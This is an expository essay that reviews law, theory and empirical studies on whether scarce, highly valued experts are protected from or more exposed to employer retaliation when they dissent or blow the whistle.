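# Are scarce, highly valued experts shielded from employer retaliation?

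## What retaliation is, and why scarcity could protect or expose an expert

Employer retaliation is harm that an employer or manager does to an employee for dissenting or reporting wrongdoing. Dissent is any open disagreement with the employer's conduct, from an objection in a meeting to a public statement or a report to a regulator. A whistleblower is a current or former member of an organisation who reports its wrongdoing to someone able to act on it. Laws in Europe and the United States forbid some kinds of retaliation, and researchers in management and psychology have long studied who suffers it and why.

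Scarcity could protect an expert from retaliation or make retaliation more likely. A hospital that dismisses its only paediatric heart surgeon, or an AI company that dismisses one of the few people who understand a training method, loses work that it cannot easily buy elsewhere, so it has a reason to tolerate the expert's objections. But outsiders also take such an expert's objections more seriously, which gives the employer a reason to suppress them. Both arguments are plausible, and reasoning alone cannot show which effect is stronger.

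### Forms of retaliation

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which sets minimum protections for whistleblowers in the member states, defines retaliation broadly. Retaliation is any direct or indirect act or omission in a work context that is prompted by a report or public disclosure and that causes or may cause unjustified detriment to the person who made it. Because omissions count, the definition covers a manager who quietly stops putting a whistleblower forward for promotion.

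The directive lists fifteen forms of retaliation, starting with dismissal, suspension and lay-off. Retaliation can also be financial, such as a wage cut, a penalty or the loss of unvested equity, meaning shares or options that employees have been granted but do not yet own and normally lose if they leave. The directive does not list equity separately, but its wording on financial loss seems broad enough to cover it. Sidelining means taking away an employee's work, staff, resources or access without dismissing them, and the directive addresses it through entries on transferred duties, withheld training and ostracism. A bad performance review or a lukewarm reference creates a record that employers can use in later decisions. Blacklisting, an understanding among employers not to hire someone, has the widest reach because it harms that person's outside option, the best job or income available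 after leaving.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US federal agency for discrimination at work, describes retaliation as a "materially adverse action" against someone who asserts rights under discrimination law. According to the National Law Review, the agency's 2016 guidance uses a general test, which is whether the employer's conduct, taken as a whole, would deter people from complaining. No single act has to be serious enough by itself, and the conduct can qualify even if it did not deter the employee in question. The EEOC's examples include surveillance, sabotage, abusive scheduling and a disproportionate workload. Taft's *EEOC Issues Final Guidance on Retaliation in the Workplace*, a law firm's summary, highlights the much smaller example of withdrawing an invitation to a weekly lunch or meeting.

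Both sets of rules protect only certain complaints. The directive covers breaches of EU law in listed fields such as product safety, public health and data protection, while the EEOC's guidance covers discrimination. A researcher who argues that a lawful product is reckless may get the same treatment from an employer as a whistleblower, but without the same legal protection.

Employers rarely give dissent as the reason for a sanction, so the two sides often dispute whether retaliation took place. A stated reason that is not the real one is a pretext. Under the American guidance, as the legal news service JD Supra noted, poor performance, misconduct (including insubordination) and a reduction in force can each defeat a claim, and any of them may also be true. The European Union addresses this problem by shifting the burden of proof. Once the employee has shown that they made a report and suffered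 a detriment, the court presumes retaliation, and whoever took the measure must prove that it had justified grounds.

### Scarce, productive and necessary

Scarcity means how few people could do the expert's work to the standard the employer needs. People often confuse it with high performance or with how much the employer needs the work. A high performer, someone rated well above the average of the work group, may still be easy to replace if many equally good applicants are available. Every company needs payroll done, yet thousands of people could do a payroll clerk's job. The last engineer who understands an old product is extremely scarce but of no use to a company that has decided to stop selling it.

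An employer should be less likely to retaliate against an expert when it needs the expert's work now and few others could do it. Together these two conditions determine the replacement cost, which is the money, time and output the employer loses when the expert leaves. The expert's productivity raises that cost only to the extent that a successor would be less productive.

An expert's outside options are separate from how hard the expert is to replace. Someone whose knowledge applies only to one firm's systems may be irreplaceable there and have nowhere else to go. A good outside option reduces the harm from a dismissal but doesn't necessarily make it less likely. A researcher who finds a better job the following week has still suffered retaliation, only with less damage.

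### Why scarcity could protect

The usual basis for the protection argument is a theory of power by the sociologist Richard Emerson. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, treated power as a property of a relationship and not of a person, and tied it to dependence:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

In Emerson's theory, A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B's dependence rises with how much B wants the things A controls and falls with how easily B could get them elsewhere. Emerson specified only the direction of these effects and left the exact function to empirical work. He defined power as the amount of resistance A could overcome in B, so A may have power for years without using it.

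The theory applies to both employees and employers. An employee depends on the employer for income, but less so with job offers elsewhere. The employer depends on the employee's work, but less so when substitutes are available. Emerson asked whether people value a physicist above a plumber because physics matters more or because physicists are harder to replace, and he thought the difficulty of replacement was decisive. A scarce expert with other offers should therefore be able to resist a good deal of pressure from an employer, including pressure to keep quiet.

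This protection can weaken over time. Emerson held that unequal relationships are unstable and described four ways they move back towards balance. An employer at a disadvantage could lose interest in the expert's project, train a second person to do the work, or make the expert more dependent on it by offering status and money. It could also try to cut off the expert's alternatives, which is roughly what blacklisting does. Emerson illustrated the use of status with a hypothetical group of five. The group's dependence on its most valued member is 5, and that member's dependence on the group is 1. Special rewards raise the second figure to 5, which removes the member's advantage. High pay and prestige can therefore be a sign of an expert's power and also a way for the employer to reduce it. Even when dependence is equal, both sides still have power because each can seriously harm the other.

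Work in social psychology leads to the same prediction. Hollander (1958), in *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit*, proposed that group members build up credit with one another. They gain it through competence at the group's main task and other valued qualities, such as standing in the wider world, and lose it when they depart from what the group expects. The balance is the amount of deviance the group will tolerate before it applies sanctions. At zero, the group no longer regards the person as a member. Hollander also suggested that a high-status member loses less credit than a marginal one for the same offence.

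Credit comes from what someone has already done, while dependence concerns what the organisation will need from them, so the two do not always belong to the same people. A brilliant recruit may be scarce but have almost no credit, whereas a popular administrator with twenty years' service may have plenty of credit and be quite replaceable. High status also brings stricter expectations about the role itself, and Hollander thought leaders risked their standing if the group doubted that they sincerely wanted to belong. An expert who criticises a project out of evident commitment to the organisation may therefore be able to draw on credit that an expert who goes to the newspapers has lost.

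In *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), the management scholars Janet Near and Marcia Miceli applied the idea of dependence to whistleblowing. They described a sequence of four decisions. An observer decides whether an activity is wrong, and then whether to report it. The organisation decides whether to halt the activity, and then whether to punish the person who reported it. Dependence matters most in the last decision. An organisation is less free to retaliate against someone who is critical to its operations or hard to replace, because that person can leave and take valuable knowledge along. Near and Miceli expected large organisations to retaliate more, because they can more easily give a departed employee's duties to someone else. These were propositions to be tested, and the only earlier study they could cite had used crude measures of dependence and found mixed results.

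### Why scarcity could expose

Expertise can also make dissent more threatening to an employer. A specialist has probably understood the evidence, so managers cannot easily dismiss the complaint as a misunderstanding, and regulators and journalists give weight to credentials. Inside the organisation, the objection often calls a manager's competence into question, and it comes from someone whose judgement colleagues respect. That threatens the manager's standing even if nobody outside hears of it, and envy of a high performer may make the manager react more harshly.

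In their model, Near and Miceli also proposed that an organisation that depends heavily on wrongdoing is more likely both to continue it and to retaliate, and that a greater threat makes punishment or silencing more likely. Experts may pose such a threat because they are well placed to find fault with the practices on which the business depends.

Credibility alone is not enough to show that experts are more exposed to retaliation, though. Near and Miceli thought that leaders might be quicker to admit and correct a fault when a credible person pointed it out, for fear that the public would side with the complaint. They also listed other responses: rewarding whistleblowers, buying their compliance, isolating them to stop the flow of information, attacking their credibility, and punishing them as an example to others. An employer that can fix a fault cheaply has good reason to listen to its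 best-informed critic. But if the remedy would cost more than the employer will accept, as withdrawing its main product might, it has a stronger motive to discredit or remove a critic who is more convincing.

Some experts' jobs require them to dissent, so doing the job well can make them a nuisance. Near and Miceli gave the example of internal auditors, whose duties may officially include reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing while they face unofficial pressure to stay silent. They cited a Defense Department auditor who complained that he was transferred involuntarily after reporting a contractor's prices for aircraft parts.

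### An illustrative calculation

A simple inequality puts both arguments on one scale. It is an illustration and not an established model, and the numbers that follow are invented. A sanction pays when

B > R + L + C

B is the benefit of silencing the dissenter, R the replacement cost, L the expected legal and publicity cost, and C the cost of colleagues leaving in response. If the employer sidelines the expert instead of dismissing them, R is the output it loses by keeping them off the work. The assumed benefit of sidelining in the example is half that of dismissal, because the expert remains in the building and can still talk.

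| Employee and sanction | B | R | L | C | Net gain to employer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Routine employee, dismissal | 100 | 30 | 40 | 10 | +20 |
| Routine employee, sidelining | 50 | 20 | 15 | 5 | +10 |
| Star, dismissal | 300 | 250 | 80 | 70 | −100 |
| Star, sidelining | 150 | 60 | 25 | 15 | +50 |

Every figure is higher for the star. Scarcity raises R directly, and it goes with the expertise that raises B. L is higher because a record of excellent reviews makes poor performance a weak pretext and because reporters take an interest. C is higher because some colleagues joined to work with the star. With these numbers, the employer dismisses the routine employee and keeps the star, as the protection argument predicts. If the star's B rises from 300 to 500, however, dismissal gains the employer 100. The effect of scarcity therefore depends on whether it adds more to the benefit of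 silence or to the costs.

Sidelining the star becomes worthwhile for the employer once the full benefit of silence exceeds 200. Dismissal becomes worthwhile at 400 but does not beat sidelining until 600. Between 200 and 600, the employer does best by taking away the star's projects and staff but leaving the employment contract alone. For the routine employee in this example, dismissal is the best sanction whenever any sanction is worthwhile. An expert could therefore be safer from dismissal than a colleague but more exposed to lesser sanctions.

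Sidelining gains the employer less if it drives the star to resign. The employer then gets the full benefit of 300, but the replacement cost goes back up to 250, and the net gain shrinks from 50 to 10. Experts who can leave easily therefore have some protection even against the quieter sanctions. Those whose skills suit only one firm, or who would forfeit a lot of unvested equity, are more likely to stay and put up with them.

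The person who decides may also face different gains and losses from the organisation. If a manager would personally gain the 300 but bear only 100 of the 400 in costs, dismissing the star benefits the manager at the employer's expense. B can also be smaller than it looks, because a dismissed expert has less to lose by speaking in public. Near and Miceli observed that some whistleblowers who believe they have suffered illegal retaliation start the process again with a complaint about the retaliation.

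People do not always weigh the consequences before they retaliate. In *Why good guys finish last*, Sumanth, Mayer and Kay (2011) noted that earlier explanations of retaliation had focused mainly on differences in power and resource dependence, and added the retaliator's emotions, thinking and need for self-justification. For example, an angry executive may dismiss someone the company needs to keep.

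### What evidence would separate the two arguments

A fair test would compare dissenters who differ in scarcity but in little else. They should have made similarly serious charges, through similar channels, against practices that mattered about equally to their employers. If the scarcer ones suffered less retaliation of every kind, that would support the protection argument. If they suffered more, that would support the exposure argument. If they were dismissed less often but sidelined more, that would fit the worked example, and a researcher who counted only dismissals would mistake it for protection. It would be better to judge an employer's conduct as a whole, as American practice does, because a lowered review, a lost project and a missing invitation may each look trivial on its own.

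Such comparisons are hard to find. Near and Miceli expected whistleblowers to be less dependent on their employers than other staff. If they were right, many of those who feel exposed never speak up, so they are missing from the data. They also warned that surveys rely on respondents' memories and their own accounts of what they did and why, that case studies generalise poorly, and that few organisations would allow a field experiment on the subject.

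Research by Kundro and Rothbard, reported by Whistleblower Network News, comes closer to the right design. It compared reactions to moral objections from "Kate" and "Kevin" at different levels of structural power. When the objector framed the complaint as concern for the company's interests, retaliation against women and against people of average power fell until it was consistent across gender and power. But structural power differs from scarcity, because a vice-president can have a lot of power and still be easy to replace.

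## Surveys of employees who reported wrongdoing

Most of the evidence on who suffers retaliation comes from surveys that ask people who reported wrongdoing what happened to them afterwards. Researchers then compare senior staff with junior staff, or people with more and less experience. The results conflict. In one early study, valued employees reported more retaliation, while at an American military base, powerful men reported less. Part of the problem is that researchers usually recorded things like rank, age or education, and not how hard someone was to replace.

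### Complaints of discrimination

*Correlates of Whistle-Blowers' Perceptions of Organizational Retaliation* (Parmerlee, Near and Jensen, 1982) used questionnaires to survey people about the retaliation that followed their complaints of unfair employment discrimination. In correlation and regression analyses, organisations were more likely to retaliate when they valued the complainant for their age, experience or education, and when the case lacked public support.

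The result for valued employees is the most direct survey evidence for the exposure argument. The result for public support concerns the consequences for the employer, which risks little bad publicity and few resignations when it punishes a complainant whose case nobody is following. Some experts will be at a disadvantage in both respects, because a complaint can be too technical for outsiders to follow even when everyone in the department understands it.

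Age, experience and education are poor measures of scarcity, though. An employee with twenty years in a job may be the only person who understands a system, or may do work that a trained recruit could do for half the pay. A master's degree makes someone scarce only if few applicants have one. Age is the most difficult of the three to interpret because age discrimination is common. If an employer already treats older staff badly, it is hard to tell how much of an older complainant's mistreatment is a response to the complaint.

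Studying only people who filed complaints can also bias the findings. An employer that wants to keep someone has good reason to settle a grievance before it becomes a formal complaint, so the valued employees who still file may work mostly for hostile employers. The invented figures below show how this could reverse the result.

| Employee and employer | With a grievance | File a complaint | Rate of retaliation | Suffer retaliation |
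|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Valued, hostile employer | 100 | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Valued, tolerant employer | 100 | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Other, hostile employer | 100 | 100 | 70% | 70 |
| Other, tolerant employer | 100 | 100 | 20% | 20 |

Both kinds of employer in the table are more lenient with valued staff. Yet 55% of valued complainants (61 of 110) suffer retaliation, compared with 45% of the others (90 of 200). A researcher who surveyed only complainants would conclude that being valued raises the risk of retaliation, even though in this example it helps people both before and after they file. There is no evidence that this happened in 1982, but a survey of complainants alone cannot rule it out.

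### Rank at a military base

Rehg, Miceli, Near and colleagues (2008), in *Antecedents and Outcomes of Retaliation Against Whistleblowers*, examined power directly, using a survey of military and civilian staff at a large US base. According to the paper's publisher, INFORMS, the base had 9,900 employees, two-thirds of them civilians. About a third of the employees (3,288) responded, and 37% of respondents, or about 1,200 people, had observed wrongdoing in the previous year. The wrongdoing ranged from theft and waste to safety problems and sexual harassment.

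Men with little power in the organisation reported more retaliation, as the protection argument predicts. Women reported more retaliation than men overall, and their own power made no significant difference. They fared worse when the wrongdoing was serious and when it affected them directly. Since INFORMS counts the wrongdoer's power as part of seriousness, some of these women had presumably accused people well placed to retaliate. Power therefore seems to have protected men, while for women the threat posed by the complaint seems to have mattered more than their own standing.

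Lack of support from others predicted retaliation against both men and women. Allies may well protect a whistleblower, but colleagues also keep their distance from someone whom management has started to punish, so some of the missing support may be a result of the retaliation. Researchers cannot separate these two effects with a single survey.

Rank on a base is also a poor guide to scarcity. The armed forces move officers between posts every few years, so a commander with great authority can already have a successor on the way. A civilian technician can be the only person who knows how to repair an old radar, yet count as weak when judged by rank.

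The most common sanctions at the base were quiet. Among people who reported retaliation, INFORMS lists poor performance appraisals (15%), tighter scrutiny by management (14%), verbal harassment or intimidation (12%), co-workers who stopped socialising with them (11%) and the withholding of information they needed for their work (10%). Even an employee the base needed to keep could face any of these. The list probably understates dismissals, because a survey of current staff misses people who have already left. If the base had pushed out its least powerful whistleblowers, the survey would understate how much power protected those who had it.

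Retaliation did not reliably keep people quiet. Rehg and colleagues found that women who had suffered retaliation were more likely to blow the whistle again, this time through external channels, though men were not. For both sexes, retaliation was associated with a worse relationship with the supervisor. An employer that punishes an internal complaint to keep it from spreading may therefore prompt the employee to go to a regulator or journalist.

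### Why rank might protect

A much larger set of data also suggests that power protects men from retaliation more than it protects women. In *Does Power Protect Female Moral Objectors?*, Kundro and Rothbard (2023) combined their "Kate" and "Kevin" experiment with three other studies, including an archival one of 33,715 people. Rothbard told Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton School's publication, that the archival questions covered retaliation for raising concerns about safety, fraud, equal opportunity or sexual harassment. Some also covered retaliation for disagreeing with management decisions, which is close to the kind of dissent that whistleblower laws often leave unprotected.

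Kundro and Rothbard traced the difference to perceived self-control, meaning the ability to restrain selfish impulses for the good of the group. Observers thought women who objected had less of it. Earlier research on the backlash against women had focused on whether people saw them as warm and friendly, but Rothbard said warmth was not the problem here.

In the experiment, participants worked on ideas with teammates and could look things up on the internet. A teammate named Kate or Kevin refused to continue, objecting that using the internet was morally wrong because it could lead to plagiarism. The researchers counted a reply as retaliation if it scolded, disparaged or criticised the objector. One participant called the objector "a petulant little child". When the objection was purely moral, only high-powered men avoided the higher level of retaliation.

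These rebukes came from temporary teammates, who would not have had to train a successor or delay a project if the objector left. The group's long-term need for Kevin's work therefore cannot explain why he was protected when he had power. The experiment is good evidence that rank and sex change how people judge an objection, but weak evidence about what happens when an employer cannot replace the objector.

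Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016), in *When Are Do-Gooders Treated Badly?*, offer an explanation based on legitimate power, the authority that comes with a position, rather than on dependence. In their first experiment, which drew on participants' own experiences at work, people saw someone who made a moral objection as less warm than someone who complied. This difference was smaller when the objector had legitimate power, because observers expected objections from someone in that role. In two further experiments, perceived warmth affected how far people intended to sanction the objector in an online task about biased hiring, and how far they actually did so in a laboratory task with a virtual team.

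If this is right, a department head can object to an unsafe plan because people expect department heads to do so. People would not make the same allowance for a brilliant specialist with no formal authority, however badly the department needs the specialist's work. Rank may have protected men at the military base for the same reason, in which case that protection would not extend to scarce experts in junior posts.

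### Good performers who lost their jobs

Strong performance seems to give whistleblowers little protection, although it might be expected to protect them better than rank because it makes a pretext harder to find. In an interview with Joshi (2005), *Whistleblowing is bound to increase*, the sociologist Joyce Rothschild, who published a study of whistleblowers with Terance Miethe in 1999, described a study of 394 whistleblowers and 218 people who saw wrongdoing but stayed silent. Of those who reported internally, 69% lost their jobs through dismissal, forced resignation or forced retirement, compared with about 84% of those who reported outside the organisation. Rothschild added that whistleblowing tends to be more common among people who have been high performers.

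Many of these people evidently lost their jobs despite a good record. A good record may still have lowered the risk, but the figures don't separate strong performers from weak ones. If 70% of the strong performers and 90% of the weak ones had lost their jobs, performance would have offered some protection even though most people in both groups lost their jobs. A comparison with the silent observers would also be useful, but Rothschild gave job losses only for the whistleblowers.

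The sample also makes the overall rate look higher than it would be for ordinary whistleblowers, because people whose employers thank them for a report and fix the problem have little reason to call a helpline. Rothschild found her participants through a support service with a toll-free number, to which a brief article in *Parade* magazine had directed would-be whistleblowers. The man who ran the service had received nearly 1,000 calls, and he shared the callers' numbers with her.

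Random samples give much lower figures. In December 1980, the US Merit Systems Protection Board, a federal agency that monitors the civil service, surveyed employees of fifteen departments and agencies. *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984) reported that about 20% of the employees who had reported wrongdoing and been identified as the source said they had suffered a reprisal or the threat of one. The board noted that the large majority had suffered no ill effects, but worried that a rate of one in five would discourage others from reporting wrongdoing.

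About 45% of the 8,592 respondents to the 1980 survey had observed illegal or wasteful activity, and 70% of those had told nobody. That leaves roughly 1,200 people who made a report, not all of whom were identified as its source. The 20% therefore represents at most about 230 people, a small group to divide by grade, occupation and performance. The Board's report breaks down willingness to report by pay grade, seniority and occupation, but its charts on reprisal show only what reporters said had happened to them and the forms it took.

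Differences in sampling probably explain much of the gap between the federal figure and Rothschild's. The federal survey would have missed people who had already left. Federal employees also had statutory protection, which Congress introduced in 1978, but it doesn't seem to have improved matters over time. A 1983 follow-up found no measurable progress in shielding people who reported. By 2010, about a third of federal employees identified as having reported wrongdoing perceived threats or acts of reprisal, according to *Caught Between Conscience and Career*, from the watchdog group the Project On Government Oversight. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) found that fewer employees perceived wrongdoing in 2010 than in 1992, so the rate of perceived retaliation did not rise simply because employees saw more to report.

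The gap Rothschild found between internal and external reporters might reflect differences between their employers as well as harsher punishment of publicity. Miceli and Near (1985) used questionnaires from nearly 8,600 randomly selected employees of fifteen organisations, and found that whistleblowers were more likely to go outside when the organisation seemed to depend on the wrongdoing and threatened retaliation. Some external reporters therefore already worked for harsher employers, and might have lost their jobs whichever channel they used.

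### Internal auditors

Internal auditors look for waste and fraud and report them to management. If being expected to report problems protects people, as the experiments by Wellman and colleagues suggest, auditors should face little retaliation even though companies can hire them from a large profession. The news item *Whistle-blowers face retaliation* describes a survey, co-written by Marcia Miceli, of 490 internal auditors who had reported misconduct at their companies. About 8% said they had experienced retaliation.

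That is less than half the rate among identified federal reporters in 1980, but the comparison overstates how much better the auditors fared, because the federal figure includes threats and leaves out people who reported without being identified. The type of misconduct also matters. Most of the auditors' cases involved waste of company resources, embezzlement, or employees who took bribes or kickbacks. The company is often the victim in such cases and benefits from finding out. An auditor who exposes a purchasing manager for stealing may anger the manager but have the board's gratitude.

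The pattern of retaliation against auditors supports this reading. Retaliation was more likely when stopping the wrongdoing would have hurt the company's performance, when the wrongdoing harmed the general public, and when the complaint was unresolved. Only about 40 people reported retaliation, so the evidence is limited, but it matches Near and Miceli's expectation that an organisation retaliates more when it depends on the wrongdoing. An official duty to report seems to give the most protection when the employer wants the information.

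It is unclear whether such a duty protects people better than scarcity does, because the surveys did not compare auditors with equally well-qualified staff who were harder to replace. The low rate of retaliation does suggest that people can report misconduct fairly safely without being scarce. In earlier research by Rothbard, which she described to Knowledge at Wharton, women who worked in human resources were more willing to raise gender equity problems because they felt that doing so was part of their job. A role may therefore lead people to report more often as well as more safely, and to include minor problems that nobody would bother to punish them for raising. Those minor reports would also lower the average rate of retaliation.

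Anonymous reporting is a particular problem for scarce experts because they are easier to identify. If only three engineers understand the flaw described in a complaint, management can work out who wrote it more easily than if any of fifty payroll clerks could have. In the auditors' survey, people who complained anonymously and were later identified may have been more likely to suffer retaliation than those who complained openly. Miceli suggested that management might see anonymous complainants as disloyal for not coming forward.

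### Combining the studies

*Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) is a meta-analysis that pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples, with 18,781 people in total. It compared the characteristics of the whistleblower, the organisational context and the wrongdoing, and concluded that context might be the best predictor of retaliation. This fits the findings from the military base, where a lack of support predicted retaliation against both men and women, while power predicted it only for men.

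Standing could matter a great deal even if the average effect of personal characteristics were weak, because opposite effects can cancel out. Suppose that power halves retaliation against men in one sample, and that a reputation for expertise doubles it in another. Pooling both as status could give a result near zero. The pooled figures also cover three different outcomes (the intention to report, actual reporting and retaliation), so the evidence on retaliation comes from only part of the total of 18,781. Relationships were stronger for people's intentions than for what they actually did, which is a reason to be careful with studies that ask how someone would behave in an imagined dispute.

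### What respondents notice

The surveys measure perceived retaliation, and valued staff may be more likely to notice it. A senior scientist who has attended every planning meeting for ten years will notice when the invitations stop, while a junior colleague who attended only occasionally may assume they weren't needed. Suppose an employer retaliates by dropping 20 of every 100 whistleblowers from its meetings, among valued employees and others alike. If 18 of the 20 valued employees recognise this as retaliation but only 10 of the 20 others do, a survey will show retaliation rates of 18% and 10%, even though the employer treated both groups the same.

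Valued employees also have more to lose. An employer can separately take away the team, research budget, bonus and prospect of promotion that they may have, while a clerk may have little to lose except the job. A researcher who counts sanctions will then record more retaliation against the valued employee, even if both employers were equally vindictive. Either effect could produce the result that Parmerlee and colleagues found in 1982.

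Powerful men at the military base also had more to lose and more occasion to notice a slight, yet they reported less retaliation, so neither effect easily explains the result. Senior staff may have overreported retaliation, in which case power protected these men more than the survey showed. The evidence that power protects men is therefore stronger than the evidence that being valued exposes people to retaliation. The latter comes from a single study, and its result has several other possible explanations.

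Findings about power are much harder to apply to scarcity. If rank protects people because others expect them to object, an irreplaceable researcher without formal authority gets no such protection. If rank protects people because the organisation depends on them, that researcher might be safer than a manager. Another questionnaire about rank would not settle which explanation is right, but an employer's own records might, because they would show whose budget and appraisal ratings fell after a complaint and how long it took to fill the last vacancy for someone with the same skills.

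## Studies of how high performers are treated by bosses and colleagues

Psychologists and management researchers have also compared how bosses and colleagues treat employees at different levels of performance. These studies measure an employee's value more directly than the whistleblower surveys did, but they cover mistreatment in general, not just retaliation for dissent. If colleagues leave a high performer out of conversations, for example, the reason may be that she reported a fraud or that she sold more than they did.

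The studies are still useful because they show what feelings and interests a boss or colleague may bring to a dispute. If a manager already envies a researcher, an objection from that researcher gives the manager an occasion to act on that envy. The studies also suggest a baseline for how often top performers are mistreated when they haven't reported anything. Suppose colleagues ostracise 20% of top performers in an ordinary year and 25% of those who report wrongdoing. A survey of the whistleblowers alone would find a rate of 25%, although reporting had added only five percentage points.

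These studies provide little evidence about dismissal, because researchers mostly asked people who were still in their jobs about treatment such as ridicule and withheld information. Most of the studies also measured performance rather than scarcity, although two of the studies of supervisors come closer to measuring scarcity, because they examined how much the boss depended on the subordinate.

### Envy among colleagues

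Kim and Glomb (2014), in *Victimization of high performers*, found that employees were more likely to mistreat high performers than other members of their work group. Their first sample consisted of 4,874 university staff in 339 groups. The second had only 217 employees in 67 groups at three organisations, but its data came from two points in time and more than one source. In this second sample, envy partly explained why high performers were mistreated more. People judge themselves partly by comparison with those around them, so a colleague who does much better can make them feel inferior, and some then try to bring that colleague down.

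Envy had a weaker effect among people who saw membership in their work group as part of who they were. Someone who regards the group's success as their own has less reason to resent the colleague who produces it. Dissent could remove this protection. If an engineer says that the group's main project is unsafe, colleagues may no longer see the engineer as working for the group, and those who used to take pride in the engineer's results may start to resent the engineer.

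A meta-analysis by Xu, Li and Kwan (2023) found that workplace envy was related to ostracism and to social undermining (damaging someone's reputation or relationships at work). The type of envy and the way researchers measured it made little difference. The direction of cause and effect is less certain. Xu and colleagues suggested, for example, that low self-esteem and a sense of unfairness might each be both a cause and a result of envy.

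Colleagues also have reasons to support a star, whose success can win rewards for a whole department. Maryland Smith Research (2017) described a field study of salon workers in Taiwan and an experiment with American business students, in which high performers met both support and hostility. Rational calculation influenced people's behaviour more than envy or other emotions did. If so, colleagues may be friendly for as long as the star's work benefits them. They would have much less reason to defend an expert whose objection could delay a product and cost them their bonuses.

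In Rutgers University's *Avoiding the Workplace Mediocrity Trap*, the organisational psychologist Cong Liu said that teams with a lot of envy often ostracise their best performers, some of whom respond by sabotaging productivity. Such sabotage would make a later dispute about retaliation harder to settle, because the employer could point to real misconduct and the employee could reply that it began only after months of exclusion.

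### Covert and open mistreatment

Colleagues seem to mistreat high and low performers in different ways. *Is it Better to Be Average?* (Jensen, Patel and Raver, 2014) studied 576 people in 62 work groups. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Both Stars and Blunderers Get Bullied at Work*, they all worked for a financial services firm in the American Midwest, where individuals and groups had performance incentives. The researchers collected data in three rounds, a month apart. Supervisors rated performance in the first and third rounds, and employees reported in the second how often colleagues had mistreated them during the previous month.

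High performers were more likely to experience covert mistreatment, such as sabotage, backstabbing, the silent treatment or withheld information. Low performers experienced more open aggression, including threats, swearing and yelling. Both kinds of mistreatment increased with the gap between an employee's performance and the rest of the group's.

Jensen and colleagues explained the difference with rational choice theory: an aggressor wants to hurt someone without suffering for it. Open attacks on a high performer are risky because the victim tends to have support within the organisation and contributes to the group's success, so covert attacks, which are harder to trace, are safer. Open attacks on a low performer are less risky because the victim is less able to hit back and a frustrated manager may quietly approve. The reports of mistreatment came from the victims, so the results fit this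 explanation but don't directly show what the aggressors were thinking.

This pattern resembles the worked example in which an employer gained more by sidelining a star than by dismissing them. In both cases, the star's value leads the aggressor to choose a less visible form of harm. But a manager faces different risks, since a colleague has to exclude a star informally, while a manager can reassign the star's project and call it a business decision.

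Smith School of Business' *Is It Safe to be an Out-of-the-Ordinary Performer?* reports that generosity protected high performers to some extent, and suggests that generous high performers gain support by helping others with their work. Generosity was measured as "equity sensitivity", which here means a willingness to give more than one receives. It made no difference for low performers, possibly because attacking them carried little risk anyway.

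Self-serving high performers were more likely than even the low performers to face open aggression, which suggests that a star's value does not always force attackers to be discreet. The researchers thought that such people irritated colleagues and superiors so much that open hostility became acceptable. A dissenting expert might lose protection in the same way if management persuaded the staff that the complaint was motivated by ego or ambition. Kundro and Rothbard's results on complaints framed as concern for the company also suggest that perceived motives matter.

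### Envious and threatened supervisors

Much of the research on bosses concerns abusive supervision, meaning persistent hostility from a supervisor, excluding physical contact. In the usual 15-item questionnaire, subordinates report whether, for example, their supervisor puts them down in front of others or denies them credit for hard work. Most of the acts it covers could also be retaliation if they followed a complaint.

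Khan, Moss and colleagues (2018), in *When and How Subordinate Performance Leads to Abusive Supervision*, proposed that a high performer can make a supervisor feel that the hierarchy is under threat. In their survey of pairs of supervisors and subordinates, better performance was associated with a greater sense of threat, which in turn was associated with more abuse. This indirect effect occurred when supervisors had a strong social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups to rank above others.

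Tariq, Weng and colleagues (2021), in *Supervisory Abuse of High Performers*, looked at envy instead. Supervisors may envy a subordinate's talent, career prospects or attention from senior management, despite having more formal power. The study covered 95 supervisors and 385 subordinates at a multinational retailer in China. Supervisors rated each subordinate's performance and, a month later, how much they envied that person. After another month, the subordinates reported how abusive their supervisor was.

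Performance had a coefficient of 0.221 in the model for envy, and envy had one of 0.177 in the model for abuse. The indirect effect is the product of the two:

0.221 × 0.177 ≈ 0.039

Supervisors were less abusive towards high performers overall, with a total effect of −0.267. The direct effect of performance was −0.306, and envy offset it only slightly. The indirect effect through envy was 0.039, which was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.019 to 0.068) but about an eighth the size of the direct effect.

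The size of the envy effect depended on the supervisor's social comparison orientation, the habit of judging oneself against others. Tariq and colleagues estimated the effects for supervisors with an average score and for those one standard deviation below or above average.

| Supervisor's tendency to compare | Effect of performance on abuse through envy | Total effect of performance on abuse |
|---|---:|---:|
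| Low | −0.014 (not significant) | −0.304 |
| Average | 0.034 | −0.256 |
| High | 0.082 | −0.208 |

In Tariq and colleagues' study, high performers suffered less abuse than weaker performers even when supervisors were highly prone to comparing themselves with others. The total effect of performance on abuse under those supervisors was −0.208, with a confidence interval entirely below zero. High performers' advantage was about a third smaller than under supervisors who seldom made such comparisons. Tariq and colleagues wrote that the indirect effect eliminated the overall negative relationship between performance and abuse when supervisors were highly prone to comparison, but their own estimates do not support this.

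The study may have missed some of the harm. Envious supervisors may have underrated some high performers, who would then have been recorded as average. The questionnaire also measured how often abuse occurred, not how severe it was, so a supervisor who abused a high performer rarely but viciously would score low. On the other hand, Tariq and colleagues noted that Chinese employees may compare themselves with others more than employees elsewhere do, so the study could overstate the importance of envy in other countries.

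Later studies found similar mechanisms. *When and how is abusive supervision enacted toward competent subordinates?* (Azeem, Haq and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 198 pairs of supervisors and subordinates in Pakistan. Supervisors envied subordinates more when they thought them competent, especially if the supervisors were worried about losing power, and envy was associated with abuse. *How contemptuous leaders might harm their organization* (De Clercq, Azeem and Haq, 2023) studied 231 such pairs across several industries and found that leaders who felt that high performers threatened their authority were more likely to abuse them verbally. Generally contemptuous leaders were also more abusive. Abused followers then did less work beyond their formal duties.

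Both studies support the idea that a particular kind of boss feels threatened by talent. They are weaker evidence that talented people suffer more overall, because other effects can outweigh that reaction, as they did at the Chinese retailer. A threatened leader may also keep a talented subordinate close instead of attacking them.

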